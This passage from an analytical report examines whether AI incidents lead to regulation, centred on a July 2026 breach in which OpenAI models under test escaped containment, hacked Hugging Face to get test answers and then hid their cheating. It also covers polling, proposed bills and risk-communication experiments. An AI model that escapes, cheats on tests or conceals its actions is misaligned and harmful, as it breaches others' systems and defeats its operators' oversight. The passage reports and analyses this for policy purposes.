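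Six cases prove little, even though they fit the pattern neatly. Two laws assigned at random among six incidents would fall on exactly those two about one time in 15. Even that figure exaggerates the evidence, because anyone choosing which features to compare can see the outcomes first. The incidents are also famous ones. The Grok and chatbot cases share other features, such as little visible benefit to the victims, so the six cases cannot show which feature led to the laws.

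After classmates made fake nude images of teenage girls in Westfield, New Jersey, and in Aledo, Texas, two of the girls, Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry, campaigned for a federal law. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a request. A bill already existed, and very few members of Congress wanted to vote against it.

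Other cases do not fit this pattern. The governor vetoed AB 1064 even though teenagers had died and the bill was already drafted. In August 2020, after Covid-19 cancelled exams in England, the exam regulator set grades with a formula that lowered nearly 40% of those teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and ministers dropped the results within days, but no law followed. Hundreds of thousands of young people had been angry at the algorithm, but they had no further demands once they got their grades back.

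Dread of losing control does not predict restrictions as well, at least so far. The laws it has most clearly led to, SB 53 and two similar state laws, mostly require disclosure. In the German survey by Cremaschi and colleagues, too, fear of losing control explained almost none of the variation in support for legal requirements. Laws that protect children have gone further and forbidden products or conduct. They may also be safer from repeal. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them, except for those on child safety.

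This comparison may understate the effect of dread on regulation, because none of the six incidents involved an AI system escaping its operators' control, as OpenAI's models did when they breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Dread may produce only disclosure rules until a frightening event occurs, after which it could produce more.

A proper test would draw incidents at random from a database, have one group of researchers record the seven conditions and the victims' ages, and have another group look up later laws without seeing those records. It would need a large sample. If one incident in 50 leads to a binding rule, a sample of 100 would contain about two such incidents, no more than there already are among the six famous cases. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20, but the whole AI Incident Database held fewer than 1,000 incidents when Richards and colleagues studied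 it.

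## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A system escaping its operators' control is the danger that many AI safety campaigners fear most. The breach is the most direct test so far of whether dread of losing control leads to lasting restrictions.

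### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' refusals to do such work and left off safeguards that protect its public products to find out the most the models could do. It meant the test to run in isolation, but the models found a way onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

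One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released widely on 9 July. Another was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out over a weekend, apparently 11 and 12 July. The company had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

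OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises what the company had missed. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty allowed the test to continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws when their intended tools did not work.

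The scale of the breach became clearer on 30 September, when Chris Painter, president of METR, testified to a Senate subcommittee. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped to investigate the breach. According to Painter's figures, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board, and about 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents then spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the test.

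The confirmed harm was modest. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some credentials and internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. Nobody was hurt, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face gave a figure for the cost in its July disclosure.

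OpenAI's own losses were in some ways worse. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

### A faulty technology or a careless company

Nobody disputes that AI models broke into Hugging Face, but people disagree about whether the technology or the company running the test was at fault. OpenAI describes models so fixed on a narrow goal that they went to extremes to reach it. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified the same problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, which partly supports his claim.

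Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames OpenAI for putting models it knew to be dangerous into a flawed environment without proper oversight. The June alarm is the best evidence for that view, because a more cautious company might have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. Politicians have also made the case sound simpler than it was. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes an experimental model that OpenAI had "released", although OpenAI was running it only internally.

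Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The victim was therefore not demanding punishment, so campaigners lacked the kind of witness who had helped pass the laws on chatbots and nude images.

The dispute affects what kind of rule people will want. A court can deal with OpenAI if the company was careless, but every developer needs rules if any advanced model might behave this way. Most of the official pressure so far has fallen on OpenAI alone, much as California suspended Cruise and let Waymo keep operating.

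| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High dread | Probably | Machines acted against their operator's wishes, though nobody has rated the breach on the psychologists' scales |
| Blame clearly traced to the technology | Disputed | The models did it, but OpenAI had warnings |
| Trust in regulators already damaged | Partly | Many people think the government does too little, which is different from having been misled by it |
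| Little visible public benefit | No | People use AI every day |
| A drafted rule ready | Yes | Two House bills already existed in draft |
| Organised advocates, weak or divided industry | Partly | Active campaigners, but a powerful industry |
| Decision rules that make a restriction hard to undo | Not yet | A federal law would be hard to repeal, but nobody has passed one |

The breach also scores high on unknown risk, because it was new and the people whose data was at stake could not have seen it happening. Based on Slovic's ratings of signal value, it should have caused alarm far out of proportion to the harm it did.

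The breach clearly met only one of the seven conditions and probably met another, while GM crops in Europe met five. Draft legislation was ready, as in the Grok and chatbot cases, but there were no victims a newspaper could photograph. Some of these scores may be too low because they were assigned with the knowledge that Congress had not acted quickly.

The text of the AI Kill Switch Act carries a printing date of 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July. As in Kingdon's account of policy windows, its sponsors could present an existing draft as an answer to the breach. Given the earlier date, the drafters were probably not thinking of an accident inside a company's own test.

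### July to December

| Month | Step | Standing in early December |
|---|---|---|
| July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | Proposal, in committee |
| July | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | Proposal |
| August | Fifteen states ask OpenAI to keep records and to halt tests of advanced hacking until it can show they are under control | Request |
| August | Alabama opens an investigation and subpoenas OpenAI | Binding demand for information, no finding |
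| September | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen demand information | Requests |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act introduced | Proposal |
| September | AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate |
| September | A legal campaign group sues OpenAI | No judgment yet |
| September | Senate subcommittee hearing | Testimony only |
| November | California sues OpenAI | No judgment yet |

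The Alabama subpoena is the only step in the table that OpenAI had to obey, and it demands only information. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer-protection law. Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI's Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026) stresses that the investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation on 10 September and chaired the hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing negligence and consumer laws might apply, but expected years of confusing rulings without a clearer statute.

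The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, goes further. Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety, and says the company told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The legal grounds are unfair business practices and public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets governments act against conduct that endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted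 each of the 80 episodes as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A judge might instead count each deceived customer as a violation. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

Congress moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends in early January, when all unfinished bills lapse, but the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

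The bill's prospects in 2027 are hard to predict. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and House Democrats elected Lieu to their leadership, so the bill will have a powerful sponsor. Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that President Trump said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the bill would need strong support from both parties.

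Less than five months have passed since the breach, which is too little time to judge its effect on regulation. Congress took about eight months to act after the sulfanilamide deaths and about 17 after the Exxon Valdez spill. But Germany took only about three after Fukushima, and politicians usually feel the most pressure in the first weeks after an accident.

### The White House and other governments

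The strongest executive action of 2026 came before the breach. In early June Trump signed an order that invited developers to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licences. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to take both offline for everyone. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

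Those controls were binding but temporary, and they applied to only one company. Lieu argues that they show the need for a statute, because officials had to adapt a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies and had no option between doing nothing and ordering a shutdown.

The government had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released it widely only after talks about its safeguards. Within days, the model took part in the breach with many of its safeguards turned off. Official scrutiny before the release therefore did nothing about the risk from testing the model.

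The administration appears to have taken no binding step in response to the breach. The White House had been reviewing a proposal for an industry body that would set standards for advanced models, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported on 20 July that officials were also considering a ban on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The OpenAI models involved in the breach were not open-source.

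The breach does not seem to have led to any new law outside the United States either. The EU already had the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It is unclear how far the duties cover a prototype that a company never put on the market. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is a research body, not a regulator.

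### What OpenAI changed on its own

OpenAI cut off its researchers' access to the prototype and tightened its internal controls, accepting that this would slow research. It brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved. In August it was delaying the release of its next model, Astra. In late September it shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

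Keeping a finished model off the market costs OpenAI more than anything a government has forced it to do because of the breach. OpenAI may have done this partly to head off regulation. It can also reverse the decision, and it alone decides when its standards have been met. Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would make such decisions easier to check if the company keeps the promise.

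### The case against new law

Delangue drew almost the opposite lesson from campaigners about the breach, telling Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without the restrictions that leading commercial models have. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with those commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines.

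Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the problem it ran into was real. The objection is a good argument against banning open models or forcing every model to refuse questions about hacking, but a weak one against a rule about how companies contain their tests. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

Robert Trager of Oxford University expects governments to restrict open models anyway, and argues that they would then have to help defend the organisations they had disarmed.

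Several senators worried about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China accepted no similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that controls the internet so tightly would let rogue agents operate freely. The concern about China applies mainly to proposals to halt development. Better containment would slow American companies somewhat, as OpenAI has acknowledged, but it would also make it harder for agents to leak company secrets.

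Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, criticised the talk of kill switches as technically naive, arguing that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He wanted the law to require monitoring instead.

### Whether opinion moved

The best available comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which interviews random samples of American adults by telephone. It has asked three times whether people expect AI to "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in their daily lives. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the March answers, and the university published a second poll under the same title in September.

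| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The March poll had a sample of 1,397 adults and a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If the September sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between the polls is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points, so the fall from 55% to 53% is indistinguishable from no change. The true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A breach that horrified the country should have produced a larger rise.

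Pessimism had grown much more in the year before the breach, by 11 points. A June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, had already found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* also reports that more people than in past years think AI does more harm than good, but an annual survey cannot isolate the effect of one event in July.

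The Quinnipiac question may be too broad to show what the breach changed. It asks about daily life, and someone could reasonably worry more about runaway agents while still finding a chatbot useful for recipes. The September poll asked about such fears more directly, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. There is no earlier figure to compare this with. In March, 80% said they were concerned about AI, but that question did not mention survival, so the lower September figure does not show that concern fell.

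Even if the September answers had been gloomier, the breach would not be the only possible cause. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He said the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone within a few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay warning that models were outpacing safety measures, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed with him. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggests that lawmakers were responding to Coxon as well as to the breach.

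The breach's effect on public opinion is hard to separate from that of the warnings, because people who warn about AI now cite the breach as evidence. Quinnipiac introduced its September results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Isolating the breach's effect would have required asking the same question in June and again in August, after OpenAI's disclosure and before Coxon's post. In the March and September figures, the breach and the warnings together had no visible effect on whether Americans expect AI to do them more harm than good.

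The breach does not seem to have made autonomous AI the public's main fear either. In September, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

### Concern and votes

Most Americans want AI regulated. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% said establishing guardrails was important. But answering a pollster takes little effort, so these results are weak evidence of *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to people when they decide how to vote.

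*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, with a margin of error of at least 1.8 points. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Exactly a quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI as important.

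So about 2% of the sample both expected extinction and ranked AI at the top, which is about 7% of the people who expected extinction (2 out of 27). Among everyone else, about 5% ranked AI at the top (about 4 out of 73). With figures this small, rounding alone could explain the gap. Believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a priority.

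This poll was taken before the breach, so it cannot show whether salience rose afterwards. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said after the November vote that people had called it the "AI election" for a reason. The group's polling had found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. That is another measure of concern, since few people would tell a pollster they oppose safety. The Democrats' victory is weak evidence too, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

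A law can pass without much public attention. Few Americans were following the drug bill that Congress passed in 1938. But when voters are not watching, legislators have less reason to overrule a well-organised industry, and a bill's details are easier to weaken.

### Whether the proposed rules fit the failure

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer a system whose development took more than $100 million in computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop or shut down the system and report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

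OpenAI could already shut its models down. It failed to contain them, and its staff did not stop the test when the alarm went off in June. A shutdown switch would not have helped, because nobody had decided to use it.

The bill might not have applied. It counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for flaws, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled once the models reached the internet. OpenAI could answer that a structured test was still running, and the bill does not define "structured testing". According to Axios, the technical report identifies the prototype as the main driver of the intrusion. The prototype would be even harder to cover, because OpenAI had never offered it to anyone or earned money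 from it.

If Congress had closed both gaps and OpenAI had treated the alarm of 27 June as an incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, apparently the same weekend as the break-in. If OpenAI had instead reported what its internal team saw a month earlier, officials would have had about four weeks to step in. The reporting duty would have been more useful than the kill switch, but only if it covered testing and the company recognised an early sign as an incident.

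The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closer because it would require audits and transparency reports from the leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). An auditor with access to internal tests might have found that agents were already reaching the internet. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing similar new obligations, so a weak federal version could leave developers with fewer duties overall. In November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws that give more protection, but the bill text did not yet include this change.

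Another House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct a federal standards agency to develop ways of tracking AI agents and identifying who built them. Such tracking could have helped Hugging Face during the five days when it did not know whose agents had broken in, but agents that had escaped and were hiding their activity would be the least likely to carry an identity tag.

Liability would instead make carelessness expensive. Ohm asked lawmakers to consider making companies responsible, whatever their intentions, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. No one has confirmed that the breach caused any of these. Hawley's broader principle that whoever breaks something pays for it would cover the breach, but the bill for 41 compromised servers is probably small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

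The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. It would probably have prevented the breach by stopping work on models like the prototype. A national pause is an extreme response if the breach is judged by its confirmed harm, the copying of four code repositories. Someone who expects a far more capable system to escape next time would call that the wrong measure and say that waiting for greater harm would be reckless.

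Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing regulation does not cover what AI companies do with models internally. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to report a loss of control only when someone is killed or injured, and its separate provision on models that deceive their developers excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour.

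The 15 states that wrote to OpenAI in August came closest to addressing what went wrong. They asked the company, which was free to refuse, to stop testing advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were under control. This would deal with the dangerous activity without affecting ChatGPT's users.

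## Experiments on how to communicate AI risk

National polls hardly moved after the Hugging Face breach, but they cannot show how people would have reacted if someone had explained it to them. Experiments can test this by showing different messages to randomly assigned groups and comparing their answers. Most experiments on AI have tested general warnings rather than news of an incident.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

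Some critics of AI, especially those who study biased software or misinformation, say that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines on one topic, either catastrophe, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

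The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
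| Present harms would be serious (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines raised belief in existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the scale. Concern about present harms did not reliably fall. The one drop that came close to statistical significance, in the second experiment, did not reappear in the larger third one. Participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

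This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers care less about bias or job losses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that ministers, editors and people who award research grants could still be distracted, since the experiments did not study them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked beyond individual readers and found that attention to present harms had not declined, and had sometimes grown, as talk of extinction spread. Legislators do not seem distracted either, since the most restrictive AI laws concern chatbots for children and fake nude images.

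### Which warnings move people to act

Concern about AI is already common. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Campaigners mostly lack people who will act on this concern.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw every message about three times.

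Messages about jobs scored highest and messages about children came second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Participants tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but does not measure how well any of them works. If 100 people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 90 would sign after reading about extinction, extinction would still lose nearly every comparison. Nobody in the survey signed anything, and it had no control group that read no message. The ranking can help a campaign that has room for only one theme, but it does not show that talk of extinction puts people off.

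Trippenbach and colleagues, who are worried about catastrophe, hope that anger over everyday harms will lead to general rules such as safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also reduce the larger risks. They admit that a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots. California's SB 243 gives some reason for that worry, since it does not require anyone to test for catastrophic risks.

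People's actions can also differ greatly from their stated intentions. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from an invented politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy, while a control group read none. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and could choose a real petition to sign on Change.org.

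In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Yet people who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation overall. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but about 3% did, or one in 14 of those who said they would. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

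### Longer warnings and live talks

A few headlines give readers little exposure to AI risk. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and large-scale harms from AI, and questioned them before and after. Afterward, the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change, was about 147,000 to 1 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 to 1 for confidence in safety testing.

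Some of the change on safety testing may come from wording, because the questions before and after were different. Readers' views on whether humans could lose control of AI did not clearly change, even though the articles were about catastrophe. With only 97 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some explanations described the systems in human terms, as thinking or deciding, and others avoided such language. The wording made almost no difference to readers' opinions. People seem to respond more to the information in a text about AI than to whether it makes AI sound human.

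In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points, and none lowered their estimate. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

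There was no control group, and Soares was measuring the success of his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, and about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. When researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares also found that the newcomers gained the most confidence in their estimates. Newcomers are easy to persuade partly because they know too little to spot a weak argument, which gives speakers a reason to include the objections.

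### News of an incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of news about AI incidents. Engagious, an American research firm, ran focus groups of conservatives and liberals who used a dial to register their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, in late July, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced those warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face breach. Participants who might have dismissed the danger as fearmongering now found it plausible, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

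Most participants had not heard of the breach, although it had been public for weeks. That may explain why the national polls moved so little.

Engagious does not report the number of participants or any scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the risk sounded like science fiction, so the breach may not explain all of the improvement. No published experiment appears to have shown news of the breach to a random half of a sample and questioned everyone again weeks later.

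All of these studies measured reactions during the session or right after it. Alexander Coppock and colleagues followed up with their participants in a 2018 study of newspaper opinion articles on other political topics. About half of the initial change in opinion remained after ten days, and most of that half remained after a month. If the effect of the headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used faded in the same way, it would shrink from a quarter of a point to about an eighth within ten days. Congress took eight months to act after the sulfanilamide deaths, so a warning whose effect lasts only a few weeks would need repeating.

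### Fear, trust and precaution in other fields

Health campaigners have used frightening messages for decades, such as photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on such messages, covering about 27,000 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was 0.43 when messages also told people they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when they did not. The researchers found no conditions in which frightening messages backfired.

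Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a stricter conclusion in 2013, that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and that measured behaviour. Few experiments met those conditions, so the disagreement is unresolved. Both analyses still favour pairing a threat with a way to respond.

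The results may apply only loosely to AI. A smoker can protect herself by quitting, but a voter who fears runaway AI can only ask someone else to act. Supporting a particular rule is the nearest equivalent to quitting, and nobody has tested whether it reassures people in the same way.

A warning's effect also depends on whether people trust the person who gives it. In 1993 Slovic reported an exercise in which 103 students imagined living near a nuclear plant and rated how 45 news items would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials lying, affected trust much more than good news did. Only one piece of good news had a strong effect, which was that a board of local citizens had been given legal power to shut the plant. If the same holds for AI companies, publishing safety reports would restore much less trust than giving outsiders the power to stop a test.

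The students were judging imaginary news, and some of the bad items may have been more serious than the good ones. In a 2004 study of British attitudes to GM food, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found that people with firm views interpreted events to fit those views. Trust therefore falls most easily among the undecided, the people campaigners most want to reach.

Announcing precautions may fail to calm people, though officials often hope it will. Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz tested this in 2005 with short texts about radiation from mobile-phone masts. People who also read about precautions, such as keeping masts away from sensitive places, tended to see more risk and to trust public health protection less. A later experiment by Wiedemann and others in nine countries found weaker and less consistent effects, but no sign that precautions reassured people.

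Labels seem to have had the opposite effect in Vermont, which in July 2016 became the first American state to require them on GM food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys of nearly 8,000 people in Vermont and the rest of the country, taken before and after that date. They reported in 2018 that opposition to GM food had fallen by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. A label may make a product feel less imposed on shoppers because it lets them avoid it, while a precaution chosen by officials mainly suggests that the officials are worried. This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two directly, and Vermont is a small state that required labels only briefly. Still, the result counts against the idea that telling people more always frightens them.

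### Whether to wait for a warning shot

People who warn about AI disagree about how much to rely on a future accident to prompt regulation. Some expect governments to do little until an AI system causes visible damage, and then to act quickly. They can point to the 1938 drug law and Germany's decision after Fukushima. Many others think it is wrong to hope for a disaster and doubt that one would help.

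One reason for doubt is that people may not recognise a warning. Suppose an AI agent that controls a city's water treatment made thousands of people ill. Early reports might blame a faulty valve, and later ones a contractor or foreign hackers. By the time investigators traced the cause to the agent, most of the public would have stopped paying attention. Campaigners who make this argument conclude that people must understand why AI might be dangerous, and know what they would want done about it, before such an event.

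An alarming event can also push governments in the wrong direction. Americans took the Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 as a warning, and the United States sped up its space and weapons programmes. An AI accident in which a Chinese system outperformed American ones could similarly lead the United States to speed up its AI development.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more pessimistic argument that no usable warning will come. It argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive, so any disaster short of extinction would come from a weaker system. Companies could then blame the person who misused it, or argue that a smarter model would have refused to help. The supplement also predicts that each escape attempt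 will seem like old news because it is only a little more competent than the last.

The Hugging Face breach is some evidence against that last prediction, since officials did respond, though not with a binding restriction. The focus groups also suggest that people don't need a theory of AI risk before an incident, since conservatives who had never heard of the breach found it alarming once someone explained it.

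Messages about AI risk also have to reach people, and most Americans do not know of the argument that AI threatens human existence. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post on research by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, reports that about a third do, and that the recent rise may be due partly to this year's incidents.

No past event can settle whether a future superintelligence would give a warning. Drafting rules and explaining the risk are worthwhile either way, so the answer mainly affects what a group should hold back. A group that expects a crisis should keep some money, political contacts and credibility in reserve for it, while one that expects no warning should use them now.

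### Whether alarm does more harm than calm

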